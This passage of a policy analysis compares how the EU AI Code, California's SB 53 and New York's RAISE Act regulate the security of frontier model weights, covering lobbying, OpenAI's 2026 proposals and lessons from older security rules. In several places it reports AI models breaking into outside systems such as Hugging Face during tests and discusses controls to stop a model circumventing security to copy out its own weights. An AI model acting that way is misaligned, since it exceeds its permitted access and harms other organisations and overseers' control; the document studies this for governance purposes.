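Microsoft's paper of February 2025, the best-documented request about the Code's security rules, criticised detailed requirements for protecting stored weights. The final Code still requires the listed controls but accepts equivalent alternatives, so Microsoft got only part of what it wanted. The Code also dropped RAND's SL3 as a fixed minimum, a more important change that Microsoft's paper had not requested, though other companies may have.

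New York's narrower definition of a reportable theft probably began in California. The Assembly committee lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". It does not say which kinds were limited or which opponents asked for this. The item on stolen weights has this limit, so it was very likely one of the kinds that were changed.

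New York then copied California's definition. MultiState reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless California's text replaced it, but does not mention any company asking her to. Industry objections in California may therefore have shaped New York's rule on stolen weights even if no company lobbied New York about it.

| Change | Documented request | Evidence that the request caused the change |
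|---|---|---|
| The Code allows alternatives to its listed controls | Microsoft asked for less prescriptive security rules | Moderate: the third draft gave companies more flexibility after feedback |
| The Code drops SL3 | None in Microsoft's paper | Weak: the drafters gave no reason |
| California limits some incidents to actual harm | Opponents' concerns, without names | Strong for opponents in general, but not for any one company |
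| New York adopts California's incident definition | None in MultiState's account | Indirect: the governor wanted California's text |
| California cuts its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Opponents' concerns, without names | Strong for opponents in general; three trade groups still called $1 million excessive |

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI first asked for an alternative to California's rules, then for stronger rules. In June 2026, it proposed a federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The proposal includes "Model weight security requirements", according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. This is a clearer call for a legal duty to secure weights than anything in the company's statements on SB 53. The summary does not specify how strong the protection would have to be.

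The company seems to want the federal government to set that duty. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named three core elements for state laws: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. Weight security was not among them, but the list for federal law included "strong security standards". Lehane also argued that states should not have to manage significant national security risks, which would probably include the theft of weights by foreign intelligence services.

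On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a month after disclosing that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

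OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, "specifically to prevent frontier models from circumventing internal security controls", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help stop a model from copying out its own weights. The proposal was not aimed at spies, criminals or dishonest employees, although some of the same controls would also hinder them.

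California's legislative session was almost over, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the changes did not pass. But by September, Lehane wrote that the company had expanded its monitoring during training and testing.

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules after several incidents in which AI models reached outside systems during tests (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Congress for stronger cybersecurity protections and clear incident reporting. He wanted the rules to apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models.

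One of Lehane's reporting proposals would require a developer to notify organisations whose systems its models had broken into. That would have covered Hugging Face, but it would not cover a theft of the developer's own weights, because there would be no outside organisation to notify. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but Lehane wrote that the company was still working out which ones. He did not ask California or New York to drop the injury test for stolen weights.

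### One federal standard

Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but neither says that states should wait for Congress. Anthropic backed SB 53 because, it wrote in its letter, AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass similar laws until Congress turns them into a national standard.

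In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress override state laws on frontier safety in exchange for national requirements. In July, Lehane still warned of "policy creep" if states added much beyond his three elements. He was more supportive of new state laws in his September article, where he endorsed four more California bills, including the two on auditors, and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He did not ask Congress to override state laws in the article, but he did not withdraw the June proposal either.

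A federal law that displaced California's and New York's could still improve the security of model weights if it set a minimum level of protection, which neither state does. If Congress only required companies to describe their security, the states would give up their own enforcement for little in return.

### Have companies accepted only what they already do?

Critics take the industry's support as a sign that the laws demand little. KQED makes this point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* argues that SB 53 asks companies to describe how they use standards but doesn't specify the standards or require independent verification. Anthropic's letter supports part of this criticism because it presents the law as formalising existing practice.

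Anthropic wrote that without SB 53, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The law would hold every covered developer to the same requirements. In an interview cited by The Next Web, a Google DeepMind employee made a similar point about AI development, asking whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

This answer is convincing on whether a company publishes a framework and whether it can quietly abandon it. It is less convincing on weight security, because a company with poor protection can comply by describing that protection accurately.

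Another criticism is that OpenAI wants stricter rules because they would hurt its competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, said the cost of extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies, but he added that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a year earlier it warned that early-stage companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

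The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from smaller competitors is fairly weak for weight security under current state law, because only developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue must have a security plan. The argument would become stronger if legislators extended this duty to smaller companies, as the three trade groups' reasoning about model risk implied they should.

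Others doubt OpenAI's consistency. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research there, wrote that companies cannot "complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of those now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's claim to support the law "a little funny" given its earlier conduct. He still welcomed the company's request, because many policymakers did not yet understand that a model can be dangerous before release.

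## Fixed controls or disclosed plans: which duty protects weights better

The EU Code names attackers and controls, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave both to the developer.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Insiders, including the model itself; outside groups comparable to ten professionals with EUR 1 million; states if the developer expects them | "Internal or external parties", whatever their skill or resources | Same as SB 53 |
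| Controls named | 18, plus seven ways of testing and monitoring the defences | None | None, but the developer must describe its own "in detail" |
| Freedom to substitute | The developer may replace a listed control with one that achieves the same objective | Complete, because the developer chooses its own controls | Same as SB 53 |
| Who checks | The AI Office, mainly from the developer's own report | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can investigate and sue | A state office collects information but has no express power to inspect; the Attorney General can sue |

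A law on weight security can name the controls a company must use, set a result the company must achieve by its own means, or require the company to disclose what it has decided to do. The first two approaches are prescriptive because the state decides how much protection is enough, while a disclosure-based duty leaves that decision to the company.

The state laws require little more than disclosure, though a developer must also follow the plan it publishes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argued that making companies write and follow their own plans works best where companies differ widely and officials cannot easily measure results. Weight security meets only the second condition. Results are hard to measure because a year without a known theft may just mean that a theft went undetected. But the companies are few, and they all have to protect very large files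 on similar machines.

California's bill became less demanding in the legislature. The July 2025 version, as summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required a description "in specific detail" and covered a developer's general cybersecurity practices as well as its weights. The final act covers only practices that secure unreleased weights and requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) restores some of the detail but keeps the narrower scope.

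The Code combines all three approaches. Appendix 4 lists controls, the Security Goal sets a result to achieve, and developers disclose both to the AI Office in the Model Report. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues also says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "the state of the art", so the Code's standard should rise as security practice improves, even if nobody updates the list.

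The public learns much less than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions, such as when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. CSET criticised this because it prevents outsiders from examining what companies do. A customer might therefore learn more about a developer's security from its Californian framework than from what the Code requires it to publish.

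### The case for prescription

A developer that pays for better security gets only part of the benefit. For example, a theft might cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $5 billion. If an extra $100 million of security cut the chance of theft from 5% to 2%, the developer would save an expected $60 million and would probably not buy it. The expected saving to everyone, including the developer, would be $210 million, more than twice what the security costs.

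This shows that the law should intervene, but not that it should prescribe security measures. Making the developer liable for the harm would give it the same reason to protect the weights, and would let it choose the cheapest way to prevent a theft. Liability would be the better solution if courts could reliably connect an attack to stolen weights, but they usually could not, and the damage might exceed what the company could pay. Liability is therefore more useful as an addition to a security standard than as a replacement for one.

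Supporters of prescription also argue that disclosure does not help people who cannot judge what a company discloses. A customer who reads that a developer uses "strict access controls" cannot tell whether 20 or 500 employees can copy the weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in November 2025 that a company could satisfy SB 53 by saying, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". This is a slight exaggeration, because the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing those risks. A document without any protocols would hardly qualify, though the protocols could be very weak.

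Requiring companies to describe their controls better, as New York has tried to do, would help only partly. Customers would not have to understand the descriptions, since specialists could compare companies and publish the results. This would help with facts such as the number of people with access. It would help less with judging whether the whole system could stop a crime syndicate, because that depends on how the controls work together and on details that a sensible company would keep secret. Even if its description were perfectly clear, a company could still decide that weak protection was enough.

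Competition is another argument for a minimum. A rule that binds every developer, such as the SL3 minimum in the Code's third draft, removes the advantage of cutting security to speed up research. Publishing plans could encourage such cuts, because a company that sees a rival using weaker security may do the same. Google's framework already allows the company to consider how well others protect similar models.

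A minimum security requirement binds only companies within the law's reach, so a foreign developer that sold nothing in Europe could ignore the EU's. This gap matters less because most of the closed models worth stealing belong to companies that sell in both California and Europe. The more serious danger is that companies may do only the minimum. Legislators can reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by requiring stronger security for more capable models.

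### The case for disclosure

Critics of prescription say that lists of controls go out of date, and password rules are a good example. Many organisations used to make employees change their passwords regularly, partly because official guidance recommended it. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against routine changes, because people who have to change passwords frequently tend to choose weak, predictable ones. A law requiring regular changes would have made security worse until the legislature amended it.

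The Code would cope better with a change like this because it accepts substitutes, but its list of objectives can also become outdated or prove incomplete. For instance, it has no specific control for compromised suppliers. In their statement with the Code, published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafting chairs asked for regular reviews and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". With both in place, the risk of outdated controls would be a reason to keep the list up to date rather than to do without one.

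Regulators may also know too little to write good rules. The chairs thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. Without enough experts, officials could require expensive controls that achieve little or overlook cheap, effective ones.

But disclosure needs experts too, because a regulator has to understand a plan before it can notice what the plan leaves out. Checking whether a server encrypts its files is comparatively simple. New York's Department of Financial Services has some relevant experience, because it has required banks and insurers to use controls such as encryption and multi-factor authentication under rules first issued in 2017. DWT describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers under the RAISE Act as broad, but the act sets no minimum level of weight security for the department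 to enforce.

Another objection is that checklists discourage thought. A security team that spends its time collecting evidence for an assessor has less time to think about how someone would break in. The retailer Target passed an assessment under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, weeks before attackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it.

This objection is strong against a law that only lists controls, but weaker against the Code, because a signatory must still meet its Security Goal after installing every listed control. Disclosure does not guarantee better judgement either. A company's lawyers may write a plan that is easy to comply with, and its engineers may then treat it as a checklist.

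The last objection is that public detail helps attackers. If a law lists the controls that every developer must use, a thief can prepare for them before choosing a victim. The thief might also find a flaw in a required product and use it against several companies. A developer that writes its own plan can choose different defences and publish only an outline.

A list of required controls reveals little, and a prescriptive law does not have to publish the details that would help a thief. The objection that publication helps thieves applies more strongly to disclosure. A developer that follows New York's "in detail" requirement closely must either tell the public more about its defences or redact the parts readers would need to judge them. Sending the details only to a regulator avoids that choice.

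### Evidence from older security rules

No law on AI weights is old enough to show whether fixed controls or disclosed plans prevent more thefts, and successful thefts may stay secret anyway. Older rules provide some evidence, though mostly about ordinary companies and criminals.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) examines state laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, the study compared changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that had not yet adopted one. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. According to the paper, breaches caused up to 35% of known identity theft, so the laws probably reduced total identity theft by no more than about 2%.

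That benefit is real but small, and much of it may not carry over to AI. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, but nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model. Companies might also have improved their security to avoid embarrassing announcements. That effect is the one that matters for weights, but the overall figure combines it with the effect of customers protecting themselves. The breach laws also required notice even if nobody had misused the stolen data yet, whereas California and New York generally require a report of stolen weights only after an injury.

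The evidence for basic controls looks better, at least against unsophisticated attackers. Cyber Essentials is a British scheme with five groups of controls, including firewalls and software updates, and the government requires it for some of its suppliers. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether these controls would protect small companies from 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with common tools. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them.

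The controls in Appendix 4.1 of the Code are similar, so this is good evidence that they are worth having. There is little evidence here that they would protect a frontier developer from a state, because an intelligence service can use flaws that no update has fixed or recruit an employee, and the study tested neither.

Research on hospitals is less encouraging about insiders. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals that declared they had met certain standards for electronic records, which included analysing their security risks and correcting deficiencies. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had made the declaration with similar ones that had not, and compared changes in their numbers of data breaches. The hospitals that declared compliance had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Accidental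 breaches by staff rose in the short term and later fell. The study found no link between declaring compliance and malicious breaches by insiders.

A hospital gives thousands of people access to patient records because their jobs require it. An AI developer can let most of its staff use a model without giving them the weights file, so controls on insiders should work better for weights than for patient records. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a company has dealt with dishonest employees just because it has met a general security standard.

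American defence contractors are a closer comparison, because foreign intelligence services want the information they hold. Contractors that handle sensitive defence information must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, and for years the Defense Department mostly trusted them to do so. In 2019 its Inspector General audited a small sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multi-factor authentication or used weak passwords. The department has since begun phasing in outside assessments for many contractors.

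This means only that a detailed rule achieves little when companies check themselves, not that the 110 requirements were bad. The lesson probably applies to the AI Office, which relies on signatories to describe their own defences. Officials could never closely inspect all the contractors, because there are tens of thousands of them and many are small. But if the EU duties covered 15 developers, inspecting each one every three years would take only five inspections a year.

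Like frontier AI developers, US nuclear power plants are few in number, and the public would bear most of the harm from a serious attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a plant must be able to stop and keeps the details secret. Each operator writes a plan for stopping them, and the Commission approves it. Mock attackers then test the plant at least once every three years.

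In the Commission's exercises during the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested, although operators knew the dates beforehand. Those plants had approved security plans, and anyone who read only the plans would have thought the plants were better protected than they were. An AI developer's framework or Model Report may give the same false impression.

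The comparison is imperfect because an attack on a reactor is hard to miss, whereas a thief in another country can copy weights without anyone noticing. A realistic test of weight security would therefore have to last longer and include attempts to avoid detection. But the nuclear rules show that a government can set a demanding standard without publishing a guide for attackers or specifying every security measure.

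This evidence is more informative about checking than about the choice between controls and disclosure. Basic controls help, notification helps a little, and both detailed rules and written plans can fail when nobody tests the result.

### Designs between the two

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to combine a firm standard with some freedom for developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. The agencies could turn some of the best practices in companies' own commitments into minimum safety measures, and could change which developers the law covers without waiting for Congress. The proposal concerns catastrophic risk in general, but weight security would be one of the easier areas to set standards for, because RAND has already described the attackers and published controls for SL3.

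Basing a security standard for weights on companies' commitments has a drawback, because most of those commitments are vague or modest. If every developer protected its models at SL2, a standard based on current best practice might only make SL2 compulsory. An agency would do better to identify the attackers who want the weights and base the standard on what it takes to stop them.

New York's 2025 text required "reasonable" protections. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT reports. That is a fair criticism of the word "reasonable", since a company could not know in advance what a court would accept. The legislature could have fixed this by naming the attackers, for example by requiring protection that would probably stop ten professionals with $1 million. The March 2026 amendment instead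 removed the requirement that the protections be reasonable.

A second group of designs ties the level of protection to what a model can do. METR publishes a template that developers can adapt for their own safety frameworks. An older version, which METR (2025) says was based on the third draft of the Code, required security that met at least RAND's SL3 goals, and more for models that posed greater risks. In its security summary, the August 2025 version asks for robust measures designed "to protect against threat actors" (METR, 2025). The template doesn't necessarily reflect METR's own view of an ideal framework, but the change shows how quickly companies can drop a fixed level from their plans once the rule behind it is gone.

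The Code's capability tiers keep part of this idea. CSET sees an advantage in setting the tiers beforehand, because a company then can't raise its risk tolerance to suit an upcoming launch. But the company still decides what each tier requires. A public body could decide this instead, for example by requiring SL3 for any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and SL4 for one that can attack well-defended infrastructure on its own.

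Such a rule would have to take effect before the model crossed the threshold, because even SL3 takes months to build. It could require developers to prepare for the capabilities they forecast, as the Code does, or to stop using the model until security was ready. Forecasts can be wrong, so a good rule would probably need both requirements. The prospect of a pause would also give developers a strong reason to start early.

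A third approach keeps the plan confidential and has an outsider check it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The expert group that Governor Newsom commissioned supported outside checks, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and citing how tobacco companies distorted the evidence about smoking.

In both sets of audits, the auditor compares a company only with its own plan. The public would learn much more if auditors used a common standard. An auditor could then publish a single sentence confirming that a developer's security met SL3 and send the evidence only to the regulator. Customers could compare companies without understanding encryption, and attackers would learn almost nothing. The nuclear exercises suggest that the auditor should have to attack the system as well as read documents about it.

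California and New York could get some of this without new legislation. Their laws already require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards. If NIST published a standard for weight security, developers would have to address it there, and any that promised to meet it would have to do so. A developer could still choose to do less and say so, but its explanation would be public and far easier to criticise than a vague promise of strict access controls.

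For the few companies with the most dangerous models, the best design is probably a standard that specifies which attackers they must defend against but lets them choose the controls. It would also require a confidential security plan and regular simulated attacks. This design sets a minimum for every company it covers, can still work as technology changes, and does not depend on the public understanding security, but it would cost more to supervise than any of the current laws. For a company whose model is barely better than one anyone can download, a published plan and a few basic controls may well be enough.

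The hardest part would be deciding what developers must do to protect weights from the most capable states. US nuclear rules do not require plant operators to defend against attacks by foreign enemies of the United States, because that is the government's job. Frontier developers may face the same governments, but they have no similar arrangement. A standard could reasonably require the largest developers to reach SL4 on their own, but it should require SL5 only if the government promises to help.
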